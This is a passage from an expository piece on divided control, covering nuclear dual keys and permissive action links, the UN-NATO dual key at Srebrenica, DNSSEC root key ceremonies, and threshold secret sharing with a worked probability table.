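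The keys also controlled only the last few minutes before launch. Either government could prevent a launch, but Britain could make the missiles look ready for one without American agreement. During the Cuban crisis Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross, the head of Bomber Command, had 59 of the 60 Thors brought to 15 minutes' readiness. He had the power to order that level of alert himself, and he apparently consulted no American authority, although the 7th Air Division must have known. American leaders were meanwhile watching the Soviet missiles in Cuba for the same kind of preparation, which they would have taken as a sign that Moscow meant to fire.

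### The Jupiters and the inspection of 1960

The United States also provided 30 Jupiter missiles to Italy and 15 to Turkey. Their range was similar to Thor's, but Thor operated under an agreement between two governments, whereas the Jupiters came under NATO's supreme commander in Europe, an American general. The launch panel again required two keys, one held by the American custodian and the other by an officer of the allied missile unit.

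Congress had expected warheads to stay apart from missiles and aircraft. Officials had assured its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of this in 1958, when Congress loosened the law on nuclear cooperation. Ramey, who ran the committee's staff, writes in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that the Defense Department did not officially tell the committee about the two keys until the committee asked. He thought the arrangement gave the United States joint custody at most. Newspapers printed photographs of the two-key system after a press visit to a Thor base, while the department still classified the same information as secret.

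In late 1960 five members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, led by Representative Chet Holifield, visited more than fifteen nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Holifield wrote to President Kennedy on the committee's behalf the following February (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1961). He called the custody system "fictional", warned of accidental and unauthorised use, and singled out the Jupiter bases in Italy and Turkey. The group's report accused the State and Defense Departments of failing to comply with the intent of the Atomic Energy Act.

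Aircraft worried the visitors at least as much as missiles did. That summer NATO had begun to keep some allied fighter-bombers on 15-minute alert with complete American bombs attached, and Congress had again learned of this late. An American custodian had to keep each bomb under his control until NATO's supreme commander released it. At a hearing earlier that year on a plan for armed interceptors, Holifield had been willing to accept that guarding a parked aircraft was almost as good as guarding a bunker, but he was sure that American custody ended "after the wheels are up".

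A firing key works only at a launch panel, which a bomb under an aircraft's wing doesn't have. The report therefore recommended fitting all nuclear weapons in NATO Europe with a *permissive action link* (PAL), a coded lock that travels with the weapon and keeps the warhead from working until someone enters the right number.

### A lock on the weapon

In April 1962 Kennedy ordered the development of these locks for weapons intended for allied forces. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), which he issued on 6 June, extended them to the weapons of American forces under NATO commands. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had objected that no single device could be expected to increase both safety and readiness.

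Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had given him five programmes to choose from. The smallest would cost $2.9 million, finish in June 1963 and cover only the Jupiters and the allied aircraft on alert. Kennedy chose the largest, which would cost $23.4 million, finish in August 1964 and also cover weapons in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters.

Wiesner described two kinds of lock. Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that kept the weapon from working until someone entered a preset number. On bombs that were hard to modify, a mechanical combination lock would cover the socket for the arming plug, and the plug would stay in a safe that could destroy its contents.

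A pilot carrying a locked bomb has physical possession of it and can drop it on a city, but he cannot cause a nuclear explosion without the code. The removable cores of the early American bombs had divided custody in much the same way, but someone had to carry a core to the bomb, whereas a code can be sent in the same message as the order to attack. Storing the Thors' warheads separately would have delayed a launch by a day or more. A code would add little more than the time needed to enter it, provided communications held.

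Wiesner expected the locks to give "probably decisive protection" against a lone psychotic, and to deter troops from using weapons without permission during a crisis or a battle. He thought they could not fully protect a weapon that a foreign power or an organised group had seized, because the thieves would have time to work on it. Full protection would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock, and engineers had not yet developed one.

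The locks came too late for the Thors, and Kennedy could not count on them in October 1962, because even the smallest programme was not due to finish until the following summer. His control over the Jupiter missiles in Turkey therefore depended on the obedience of the men who held the American keys. Two days before he announced the blockade of Cuba, he had the Joint Chiefs send new orders to the Americans at the Jupiter bases. According to History News Network's *The President Makes Certain that His Orders Have Been Carried Out*, they were not to fire without his direct personal authorisation, even if the Soviet Union attacked them. He then checked that the official responsible had passed the orders on.

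The host countries' keys gave them no say over whether they kept the missiles. Kennedy secretly promised the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that he would remove the Jupiters, and they were gone within months. *Pot Pie Withdrawal*, an account of their removal, describes Italian and Turkish resentment at being "informed rather than consulted".

### Two people and one code

Under Thor's dual-key system, each missile crew had a single American authentication officer. The American side had no two-person rule, so he could turn his key without a second American's agreement, even if he was bribed or deranged. Holifield's group saw a similar weakness elsewhere and wanted at least two American guards with every weapon in transit.

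The United States applied the two-person rule to its own Minuteman missiles, which entered service in late 1962. Two officers in an underground control centre had to turn their keys together, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. In August 1963, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), officials put off deciding whether to add coded locks to these missiles until they had seen a feasibility report. Unlike the two-person rule, a coded lock stops even two officers who agree to launch without authorisation, as long as neither has the code.

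Splitting a code can put it under a two-person rule. Suppose the code is 7294. The simplest method is to give 72 to one officer and 94 to the other. This is weak because each officer then has only 100 possibilities to try instead of 10,000. A better method is to give the first officer a random four-digit number, say 3816, and the second officer whatever must be added to it, digit by digit and without carrying, to make 7294. Here that is 4488, because 3 plus 4 is 7, 8 plus 4 is 12, which counts as 2, and so on. Each officer's number on its own is consistent with all 10,000 possible codes, so neither officer has learned anything about the code.

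Two governments could each hold half of a code in the same way, making it a dual key. Whoever holds the halves, losing one makes the weapon unusable. A cautious headquarters will therefore keep spare copies, which increases the risk of theft.

### Whoever has the number

A coded lock restrains only people who do not know the code, so the effect of the 1962 locks depended on who held the codes. Wiesner told Kennedy that any level of command could hold them. If a distant headquarters held them, an attack that cut communications could leave a unit's weapons useless. If necessary, the American custodial officer with the weapon could hold the code himself, and the weapon would then be as ready as it had been without a lock.

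The weapon would also be hardly safer from the custodian than before. Like the American officer at a Thor site, he would be the only person whose consent the allied unit still needed. The lock would still improve on the Thor key in one respect, because nobody could enter a code by accidentally leaning on a panel.

Wiesner also raised the question of whether many weapons should share one number or each have its own. A shared number would let a single message release a whole force, but a single leak could do the same. Separate numbers would limit the damage from a leak, but someone would have to send the right number to the right unit during a war.

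The White House papers set these out as options and do not show how far down the chain of command the codes went in practice. Pre-delegation gives some reason to think that presidents did not keep all the codes to themselves, because a commander authorized in advance to use a locked weapon would also have needed its code.

Wiesner reassured the president about readiness by telling him that he could, if necessary, release the numbers to the custodians in the field and return to the arrangements of 1962. Reversing that release would be harder, because each custodian would know a working number until someone reset the lock.

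## United Nations missions: separate commanders, suppliers and approvers of force

A large United Nations (UN) peacekeeping mission can divide authority among dozens of governments, compared with two for the Thor dual key, because the UN has no army and borrows soldiers, aircraft and hospitals from its member states. In Bosnia between 1993 and 1995, the UN and the NATO alliance also both had to approve any air attack. Critics often blame this dual key for the fall of Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 men and boys in July 1995.

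### Who can order what in a peacekeeping mission

The Security Council gives a mission its mandate and the General Assembly approves its budget. In the field, a head of mission, usually a civilian, is in charge of everyone the UN has sent. The current rules are in the UN policy *Authority, Command and Control in United Nations Peacekeeping Operations* (2019). The UN planned to review the policy by October 2021, but its training course *How Peacekeeping Operations Work* (2025) still cites it as the governing policy.

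The *force commander*, a general lent to the UN by a member state, directs operations. He can assign tasks to any military unit but needs the head of mission's agreement for a major operation or redeployment.

Each contributing state still administers its own troops through a senior officer in the contingent, who handles pay, personnel and internal supplies. The state is also largely responsible for discipline. The UN can make preliminary inquiries, investigate if the state does not do so in time, and send a soldier home, but only his own country can punish him.

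A civilian, the director of mission support, is responsible for most transport and supply. The director assigns work to engineering units, medical units and cargo aircraft, even when soldiers operate them. The UN pools these units because every part of the mission needs them. The force commander has sole authority only over combat units, such as attack helicopters.

Unlike an American combatant commander, a UN force commander cannot give orders to his main supplier, the director of mission support, so the head of mission has to settle disputes between them. Nobody in the mission can settle a dispute with a contributing state this way, because no UN official can give orders to a government.

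The policy forbids soldiers to act on instructions from their own capitals and requires them to report any they receive. But it gives governments a legitimate way to intervene. If a contingent's senior officer thinks the mission is using his unit contrary to his country's military doctrine, he can complain to the force commander and then to the head of mission. If neither satisfies him, he can refer the matter to his government. A government can also withdraw its contingent early if it gives adequate notice. A force commander who wants to keep a battalion will therefore hesitate to give it an order that its government would strongly oppose.

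### A helicopter for two wounded soldiers

Suppose a roadside bomb wounds two soldiers on patrol, three hours by road from a hospital. UN medical planners aim to start first aid within ten minutes and surgery within two hours, so the soldiers need a helicopter. A different country has provided the mission's medical helicopter and its crew.

The battalion radios its sector headquarters, which passes the request to mission headquarters. The force commander can order the patrol to secure a landing site and can send an attack helicopter as an escort. But the medical helicopter is one of the pooled aircraft, so by default the director of mission support has to release it, and the air operations centre in his division schedules the flight. The crew's country has already agreed with the UN what kind of work the aircraft will do. If the pilot thinks landing near an ambush goes beyond that agreement,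 his national commander can object, and the formal procedure for resolving the objection is far too slow for a bleeding casualty.

Each of these people has a good reason to be involved. The director of mission support knows whether another emergency needs the helicopter, and staff in the air operations centre know what else is flying. But the soldiers may die if one official is slow to answer the telephone.

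Reviewers had complained about this kind of delay for years. In 2015 an independent panel chaired by José Ramos-Horta, a former president of Timor-Leste, criticised the UN for running field missions with administrative procedures designed for headquarters. The International Peace Institute (2017), a research organisation in New York, urged the UN to bring its evacuation procedures into line with best practice. The same year, a UN review of peacekeeper deaths, led by the Brazilian general Carlos Alberto dos Santos Cruz, also called for better care and evacuation of the wounded.

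In 2019 the UN changed the default with a policy that tells larger missions to delegate the authority to launch evacuations to field offices and sector headquarters "where appropriate". Each mission's written procedures must state who holds this authority, and every mission also needs a standing procedure for using pooled aircraft at short notice. With delegated authority, the sector headquarters in the example could launch the helicopter itself and tell mission headquarters afterwards. The mission in Mali tried this, and *Improving Casualty Evacuations in UN Peacekeeping* (Smith, 2022) examined its experience.

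Delegated launch authority is a form of pre-delegation, but it is much easier to accept than nuclear pre-delegation because a mistaken launch does not start a war, though it wastes fuel and may leave another casualty waiting. The words "where appropriate" still let a cautious head of mission keep the decision at headquarters, and delegation does not override a contributing country's refusal to let its crews fly at night or under fire.

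### The UN key and the NATO key

The war in Bosnia began in April 1992. In spring 1993 the Security Council declared Srebrenica and five other places "safe areas", and the UN Protection Force (UNPROFOR) was supposed to deter attacks on them. Its troops were lightly armed and thinly spread, so any serious force would have to come from NATO aircraft based in Italy.

The UN and NATO disagreed about who should decide when to use air power. According to the United Nations' *Srebrenica Report* (1999), the inquiry that Secretary-General Kofi Annan presented to the General Assembly, some NATO members wanted to strike at times and places of NATO's choosing. Annan's predecessor, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, insisted on hearing from his own representative in the region first, because the UN was responsible for the safety of its people on the ground. He also wanted to keep *close air support* separate from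 *air strikes*. Close air support meant attacking forces that were attacking UN troops. Air strikes could hit a much wider range of targets and made the UN look more like a party to the war.

The compromise was a dual key. By July 1995 Boutros-Ghali still held the UN's authority over air strikes, while his special representative, Yasushi Akashi, decided on close air support. A request for close air support from the Dutch battalion in Srebrenica had to pass through five stages:

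1. The battalion commander asked the sector headquarters in Tuzla.
2. Tuzla passed the request to UNPROFOR's headquarters in Sarajevo.
3. Sarajevo passed it to UN headquarters for the former Yugoslavia, in Zagreb, where General Bernard Janvier, the force commander, advised Akashi.
4. Akashi turned the UN key by approving the request.
5. The head of NATO's Southern Command turned the NATO key and sent the aircraft.

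Only Akashi and the NATO commander held keys, but Tuzla or Sarajevo could also stop a request by not passing it on.

The system had already blocked force once, in April 1994, when NATO wanted to bomb Serb forces attacking the safe area of Goražde and Akashi refused because he was trying to arrange a ceasefire. In May 1995 the UN did approve air strikes near Sarajevo, and the Serbs responded by taking hundreds of peacekeepers hostage. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, General Rupert Smith, the UNPROFOR commander in Sarajevo, argued for more aggressive action to break this cycle of escalation and retreat. Janvier instead restricted air power to a last resort.

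### Srebrenica, 6–11 July 1995

Serb forces attacked the Srebrenica enclave in the early hours of 6 July. Just before 13:00 a tank fired directly at a Dutch observation post called Foxtrot. Within about an hour the battalion commander telephoned Tuzla to ask for close air support, and the officers there agreed. In Sarajevo General Smith was on leave, and his chief of staff, who was also Dutch, discouraged the request because he did not think it met Janvier's criteria. Two more Dutch officers, on Janvier's staff in Zagreb, apparently agreed with him.

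On 8 July the Serbs hit the post again. The battalion commander asked a second time, and the chief of staff again discouraged him, preferring to withdraw the men. At 14:26 Serb soldiers walked into the post unopposed. Boutros-Ghali met Akashi, Janvier and Smith in Geneva that day to discuss the future of the mission, and nobody mentioned the attack.

They learned how serious the situation was by telephone at 08:40 on 9 July. Akashi temporarily delegated his authority over close air support to Janvier, who left for Zagreb at once. When Akashi returned later that day, an aide told him that Zagreb had received no request for air support. This was true because Sarajevo had turned the requests down.

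By that evening the Serbs held 30 Dutch soldiers and were a kilometre from the town. Akashi and Janvier ordered the battalion to block the roads from the south and warned the Serbs that NATO aircraft would respond if they attacked the blocking force. The UN headquarters in Sarajevo sent a written request with target information to the headquarters in Zagreb, which kept it as a standing request. The Dutch commander now doubted air support would work, because he feared Serb guns to the north would shell the enclave in response.

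At about 18:30 on 10 July, Serb infantry appeared on the high ground above the town. Dutch troops fired flares and shot over their heads, and the Dutch commander asked for air support again. This time the headquarters in Tuzla and Sarajevo both approved the request, so it reached Janvier. His chief of operations told him aircraft could be ready within an hour and could fly at night.

Janvier gathered his staff at 19:55. He remarked that there were no targets, and one of them replied that two tanks and some artillery had been identified. He had his chief of staff ask the Dutch defence minister for his government's view. The answer was apparently that the government would accept whatever Janvier decided, even if the Serbs retaliated against the hostages. Then a message arrived from the battalion commander, who thought air support would not be useful at that moment but wanted it ready by 06:00.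 Janvier decided to wait until morning, citing the darkness and the risk of hitting friendly troops.

Around midnight the battalion commander told the town's leaders that NATO would launch a massive air strike at 06:00 unless the Serbs withdrew. He had misunderstood, or someone had misinformed him. At about 07:00 on 11 July his soldiers were in their bunkers waiting for the air strike, while staff in Zagreb were waiting for word that the Serbs had attacked again. When the battalion telephoned Tuzla to ask where the aircraft were, staff there replied that they had no record of a request.

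The battalion seems to have sent a request for air support at 07:45, but the staff in Sarajevo later did not remember receiving it. A second request did not reach Sarajevo until about 10:00. Accounts differ on whether someone in Tuzla had found it incomplete, it was on the wrong form, or the fax line was down. The staff in Sarajevo wanted more targets added and forwarded it at about 10:45. The NATO aircraft had been in the air since 06:00 and were returning to Italy to refuel. They would not be available again until about 14:00.

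The Serbs resumed their attack at about 11:00. Janvier recommended approval at noon, and Akashi gave it at 12:17. They signed the standing request of 9 July, so in their view the morning's paperwork had made no difference. A witness saw a Serb flag above a bakery in the town at 14:07. At about 14:40 two aircraft dropped two bombs.

The Bosnian Serbs threatened to kill the Dutch hostages and shell the refugees if the bombing continued. The Dutch defence minister telephoned the UN envoy, Yasushi Akashi, and asked him to stop the bombing, which he did. Reuters footage from the next day, *UN envoy Yasushi Akashi defends decision to suspend airstrikes against Bosnian Serbs* (1995), shows Akashi telling reporters that the minister had feared for his soldiers.

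The United Nations inquiry counted at least three and possibly five requests that officials at various levels turned down before the town fell. It does not record NATO refusing any of them. The first two requests never reached the people who could approve them. On 10 July Boutros-Ghali's representative briefed the Security Council without mentioning them, and apparently nobody at UN headquarters in New York knew about them.

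Earlier bombing might have saved the town. Serb documents suggest that the attack began with limited aims and that the commanders decided to take the whole enclave only after advancing more easily than expected. But the Dutch commander could have been right about the guns to the north, and sending two aircraft on 6 July might have led to the same hostage threats five days sooner.

### The London conference and the bombing that followed

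On 21 July ministers from the countries with troops in Bosnia, along with others, met in London. They reached no real consensus, and Russia objected to the conclusions. But the British chairman announced that any attack on Goražde would meet a "substantial and decisive response", including air power. He made no such promise about Žepa, another safe area, which the Serbs were attacking at the time and captured within days.

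NATO's council turned the statement into rules on 25 July. NATO aircraft could now attack troop concentrations and other targets in a wide area around Goražde, for as long as NATO and UN military commanders jointly thought necessary. On 1 August the council extended the rules to Sarajevo, Tuzla and Bihać. Akashi complained to UN headquarters in New York that this made air strikes practically automatic. Boutros-Ghali overruled him and delegated the UN's authority over air power to Janvier with immediate effect.

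There were still two keys, but military officers now held both. The UN's key had moved from a diplomat, whose main job was to keep all sides talking, to Janvier, the general who commanded the troops. Janvier was reluctant to bomb, as he had shown on 10 July. When American officials urged him in August to remove exposed personnel in case of air strikes, he replied that some of the mission's work could not be done without risk.

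On 28 August a mortar round hit the Markale marketplace in Sarajevo and killed 37 people. Janvier was away on personal business, so the UN key had passed to General Smith in Sarajevo. Smith decided to use it but waited for most of the day because a detachment of peacekeepers leaving Goražde was still in Serb territory. To avoid alerting the Serbs, he did not tell their commander, General Ratko Mladić, that UN experts had traced the round to Serb guns, and he was vague to the press. The detachment crossed the border that evening, and Smith turned the key at about 20:00.

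He had spoken several times to the NATO commander who held the other key, but he did not consult his UN superiors or the governments whose troops he commanded. UN headquarters in New York found out six hours later.

NATO began bombing at 03:00 on 30 August, and British, French and Dutch guns of a new Rapid Reaction Force also fired 600 rounds. Akashi wrote to the Bosnian Serb leader, Radovan Karadžić, that UN officials were "not in a position to stop those operations". Akashi himself could not stop them, but the UN still had influence through its generals. NATO paused on 1 September so that Janvier could negotiate with Mladić, whom he met for 13 hours. When the Serbs failed to withdraw their heavy weapons by the deadline, Janvier and his NATO counterpart decided together to resume, and 90 aircraft took part in the attacks of 5 September. The bombing stopped in mid-September after the Serbs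 agreed to pull those weapons back from Sarajevo. American-led talks in Dayton, Ohio, produced a peace agreement in November.

### What a single key would have changed

The contrast between July and August is the best evidence that the dual key caused the paralysis. In July, requests went through three headquarters to a civilian who had reason to fear for his troops and his negotiations. In August, one general in Sarajevo approved a far larger operation about nine hours after the shell landed, and most of that delay was to protect one convoy. Goražde in 1994 is an even simpler case, because NATO wanted to bomb and the UN refused.

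By the end of August, however, much besides the key had changed. The UN had spent two months moving its troops out of the Serbs' reach, and the Rapid Reaction Force had its guns in position above Sarajevo. Croatia had retaken most of its Serb-held territory, which left the Bosnian Serbs exposed. The United States was pressing for a settlement and wanted a credible threat behind it. Smith could turn his key quickly partly because the Serbs could no longer easily take hostages in response.

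The rival explanation is that governments had never agreed on what they wanted in Bosnia. A 2015 conference report from the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum treats the major powers' failure to agree on a strategy as a central cause of what went wrong. The United States was the keenest on bombing but, unlike Britain, France and the Netherlands, had no soldiers on the ground whom the Serbs could seize. The Dutch state's inquiry, by the Netherlands Institute for War Documentation (NIOD), concluded in 2002 that the government had sent its battalion with an unclear mandate to keep a peace that did not exist. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the findings.

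If NATO had held the only key, this disagreement would have moved to its council, which decides by consensus and included Britain, France and the Netherlands. The Dutch minister who asked Akashi to stop the bombing on 11 July could have asked NATO instead, and it is hard to imagine the alliance refusing while Serb soldiers held Dutch soldiers at gunpoint.

The UN's legal position also changed. Its officials had argued that a broader use of force would need a new mandate from the Security Council, but in September they defended the bombing under the 1993 resolution. The United Nations inquiry attributes the change to a shift in political will since the London meeting.

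The disagreement therefore explains more of what happened in July than the dual key does. The early requests failed because officers in Sarajevo and Zagreb applied a cautious policy, which they would probably have applied even with a single key. But the dual key let governments avoid admitting that they disagreed. They could promise to protect the safe areas while leaving a UN official to decide, on each request, that it was not yet time to use force. The long chain of headquarters made this worse, because a request refused in Sarajevo did not go on to Akashi, New York or the Security Council for a decision.

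Once the governments mostly agreed, it did matter who held the key. The UN Secretariat had reservations about the air campaign even after it began, and Akashi had opposed the new rules, so either might have delayed it for days. Smith acted quickly, but he committed troop-contributing governments to a battle without asking them. The Serbs' military response was light. They shot down one French aircraft and fired a few rounds at UN positions without hurting anyone. If they had caught the convoy from Goražde, those governments would have wanted to know why nobody had consulted them.

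## Split keys in cryptography: signing the root of the internet's name system

A threshold scheme needs only *k* of its *n* holders, so unlike the dual key in Bosnia, it can still work when some are absent or refuse. The internet's name system has relied on such schemes since 2010 to protect its master key. Whenever the operators use the key, at least three of seven volunteers from outside their organisations are supposed to take part.

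### What the master key protects

To reach example.com, a computer first needs the site's numerical address. It sends the name to a *resolver*, a server that an internet provider usually runs, and the resolver works through the name from right to left. The *root zone*, a short file at the top of the Domain Name System (DNS), lists the servers responsible for .com, .uk and every other top-level domain. The .com servers point to the servers for example.com, which give the address.

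The designers of DNS gave it little protection against forged answers. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) lists phishing and redirected email among the results. The DNSSEC extensions let each zone sign its answers with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The root signs a fingerprint of .com's key, .com signs a fingerprint of example.com's key, and example.com signs its own address. A resolver that already has the root's public key can check the whole chain.

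Someone who stole the root's private key could sign a false .com key, then use that key to sign a false address for any bank with a .com name. The thief would still have to get the forged answers to victims, for instance by controlling part of their network, and the victims' browsers would still check the bank's security certificate. A forger often does not need a key at all, because many domains are unsigned and many resolvers do not check signatures. But a resolver that does check them has no higher key to check the root key against.

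### Who decides, publishes and signs

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit, coordinates the name system. Its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) manages the root zone under an older name, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). PTI checks requests from operators of top-level domains to change their entries. Verisign, an American company that also runs .com, then makes the changes and sends the new file to the twelve organisations that operate the root servers. Those organisations neither make policy nor modify the data, according to IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), which contains the rules for the master key.

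PTI keeps the master key, formally the *key signing key*, and uses it only to sign the root zone's list of public keys. Verisign keeps a *zone signing key*, which signs the rest of the zone. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) notes that in most zones one organisation operates both keys. At the root, nobody who helps control one key may help control the other.

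This is a separation of functions rather than a dual key, because PTI does not approve each signature that Verisign makes. Verisign could sign a false entry for .com, and resolvers would accept it. PTI could refuse to sign Verisign's next key, but Verisign would already have PTI's signatures for the rest of the quarter. PTI could also forge entries by using the master key to sign a zone key of its own. Each organisation therefore needs internal controls against its own staff. The split is more useful for recovery. If Verisign's key leaks, PTI can sign a new one without any change to resolvers.

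Until 2016 the United States government also had a veto, because an agency of the Department of Commerce had to approve each change to the root zone before Verisign made it. The department also set requirements for the master key, as shown in the first draft of the rules, *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (Ljunggren, Okubo and colleagues, 2010). Other governments disliked one state having this power, even though the agency mainly checked that ICANN had followed its procedures. The approvals ended when the government's contract with ICANN expired on 1 October 2016. Verisign maintains the root zone under a contract with ICANN, so authority over routine changes is now less divided.

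### A key ceremony, step by step

The private half of the master key exists only in encrypted backups and inside *hardware security modules*, tamper-resistant devices that can sign data without revealing the key. PTI has two secure sites, in California and Virginia. About every three months, people meet at one of them for a *key ceremony* to sign Verisign's keys for the coming quarter. A normal ceremony goes roughly like this:

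1. Verisign sends PTI the public keys it intends to use.
2. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness together open the safe room.
3. Two safe security controllers each open a safe. One safe contains the modules and the other contains deposit boxes.
4. At least three of the seven *crypto officers* unlock their boxes with metal keys they have brought from home. Each box contains a credential, a smart card in a numbered, tamper-evident bag.
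5. The module accepts three cards, one at a time, with the officers' PIN, and is then ready to sign.
6. A Verisign representative reads out a fingerprint of the request. The others compare it with the one on the screen, and the module signs.
7. The participants deactivate the module and lock everything away in new bags. PTI sends the signatures to Verisign.

This takes at least seven people in four roles. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the crypto officers to have no affiliation with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, they also serve as witnesses who attest to the wider internet community that the ceremony was in order. PTI streams the ceremonies on video and publishes the scripts, audit logs and photographs, which IANA's *DNSSEC Information* lists along with reports by independent auditors.

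The outside officers have limited physical control because their cards stay in PTI's building. Staff who drilled the deposit boxes and knew the PIN could use the cards without the officers. But they would leave broken locks, torn bags and video recordings, which the officers would probably discover at the next ceremony. The officers are therefore a better safeguard against secret misuse than against misuse by an organisation that no longer minds being discovered.

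### A broken lock and a pandemic

In February 2020 the lock on one of the safes in California failed the day before a ceremony. The ceremony could not go ahead, however many crypto officers attended, until a locksmith drilled the safe open. It took place four days late. Internet users noticed nothing, because Verisign still had signatures from the previous ceremony. Under the current rules, Verisign should have at least 33 days' worth of signatures left even if a ceremony reveals that the master key is gone.

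The pandemic then kept the officers from traveling to the April ceremony, so ICANN had to let them attend by video. They sent their deposit-box keys to California, where staff opened the boxes while the officers watched. This was a form of pre-delegation, because an officer who saw something wrong could object but could not take his key back.

The April ceremony also produced nine months of signatures instead of three, so that nobody would have to travel for the next two ceremonies. PTI keeps the extra signatures and releases them to Verisign as they are needed. Officers who changed their minds could not have stopped the releases by staying at home, just as a fuel service cannot stop a launch once the tanks are full.

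In a declared disaster, IANA allows departures from the normal procedures if PTI's management consents to them, documents them and limits them to what signing requires. PTI therefore decides when to relax the check that the officers are supposed to provide on it. That was easy to defend in 2020, because if the signatures had expired, every resolver that verifies them would have begun rejecting valid answers.

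### The change of key in October 2026

PTI had replaced the master key only once before, in October 2018, a year later than planned because too many resolvers seemed unready. ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported minimal disruption. The pandemic delayed the next replacement, and so did a later change of hardware modules, which required PTI to generate a new key in 2024.

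PTI published that key in January 2025, 21 months before using it. Resolvers that update automatically accept a new master key only after seeing it signed by the old key for 30 days. Hackaday notes that an attacker would therefore have to keep up a false announcement for over a month. Before the change, more than 95 per cent of the resolvers that report such data had adopted the new key. Wessels and Arends wrote on behalf of Verisign and ICANN in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that the preparations had gone smoothly.

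The root zone switched to the new key on 11 October 2026. Four days later ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no large failures, but mentions an administrator whose mail servers had stopped resolving signed domains, which delayed email. Niiranen (2026), in *ASUS missed the key*, tested a year-old router with its manufacturer's latest firmware and found that it trusted only the old key. Reddit's main address still worked, but its images did not load because the router rejected valid answers for the image servers. A test of one router is little evidence of how common the fault is. PTI plans to revoke the old key on 11 January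 2027.

An emergency change would be much harder. If PTI lost the master key, it would have to publish a replacement within 48 hours and give resolver operators at least 30 days to install it. Automatic updates depend on a signature from the old key, so many operators would have to install the new one by hand. A manufacturer that missed a deadline with 21 months' notice would be unlikely to meet one with 30 days' notice. Losing the master key could therefore do nearly as much damage as leaking it, and PTI's backups have to guard against both.

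### Two points on a line

PTI's backups are encrypted copies of the master key. Seven more outsiders, the *recovery key share holders*, have shares of the key that decrypts the backups, and any five of them can rebuild that key. If it were split by addition, like the weapon code in the Thor example, losing one share would make it impossible to rebuild. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that tolerates lost shares.

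To split the number 5 among three people so that any two can recover it, a dealer picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 5 and has a random slope, say 3. The line's height at any point *x* is then 5 + 3*x*. The dealer gives the first person the height at *x* = 1, which is 8, the second the height at *x* = 2, which is 11, and the third the height at *x* = 3, which is 14. The first and third can work out that the line rises by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step, so it must cross the axis at 5, one step back from 8. One person alone cannot recover the number, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

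With ordinary numbers, a share can still reveal something about the secret. If the first person knows that the slope is positive, the secret must be less than 8. Shamir's scheme avoids this by keeping only the remainder after division by a prime number. With the prime 11, the shares become 8, 0 and 3. Each of the eleven possible secrets now has exactly one slope that would give the first person an 8, so that person learns nothing about the secret from the share.

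To require *k* people instead of two, replace the line with a polynomial of degree *k* − 1:

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*ₖ₋₁*x*ᵏ⁻¹ (mod *p*)

Here *s* is the secret, *p* is a prime larger than both *s* and *n*, and the other coefficients are random numbers from 0 to *p* − 1. Person *i* receives *f*(*i*). Any *k* points determine the polynomial, and its value at *x* = 0 is the secret. With only *k* − 1 points, every possible secret fits exactly one polynomial, so *k* − 1 people who pool their shares learn nothing about the secret. A five-of-seven scheme uses a polynomial of degree four.

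The people present can find the secret *s* without drawing the curve if each multiplies their share by a weight and they add the results. The weights depend only on who is present. If the people present have points *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, the weight for person *i* is the product of *x*ⱼ / (*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ) over every other person *j* present. For the first and third people in the example, the weights in ordinary arithmetic are 3/2 and −1/2, so the secret is 8 × 3/2 − 14 × 1/2 = 5.

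The basic scheme has two weaknesses. Whoever creates the shares knows the secret at that moment, and if a holder hands in a false share, the others calculate a wrong answer and cannot tell from it who lied.

### A shared secret and a shared device

When *k* people combine their shares of a secret, anyone who sees the result can copy it and use it alone from then on. A crypto officer's card, by contrast, only gives access to a device that holds the secret. Three officers who stole their cards could not sign anything without the device, and PTI could issue new cards. After a normal ceremony, none of the participants knows the master key, so they have to meet again to use it.

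The drawback is that everyone has to trust the device and whoever keeps it. PTI can lock the modules away or destroy them even if the officers object, and a hidden flaw in a module might leak the key without anyone inserting a card. Proposals for AI chips that run only with several parties' approval have the same drawback.

PTI's backups combine both methods. Five recovery share holders could meet anywhere and rebuild the decryption key, but PTI keeps the encrypted copies of the master key in its own safes. Neither side can recover the master key alone, which makes this arrangement close to a dual key.

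### How many holders, and how many must agree

The threshold, *k*, affects both misuse and reliability. As an invented example, suppose each holder independently has a 1 per cent chance of misusing a share and a 5 per cent chance of being unavailable when needed. Misuse requires at least *k* corrupt holders, and a proper request fails if fewer than *k* are available.

In a two-of-three scheme, exactly two holders can be corrupt in three ways, each with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99, and all three are corrupt with probability 0.01³. The chance that at least two are corrupt is therefore about 0.03 per cent. The same calculation, using a 0.05 chance that each holder is unavailable, gives a chance of about 0.7 per cent that at least two are unavailable.

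| Holders needed | Misuse | Failure to act | Misuse with a 0.1% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 5% | 1.1% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.01% | 9.75% | 0.11% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.7% | 0.13% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.003% | 0.0006% | 0.103% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.0000002% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

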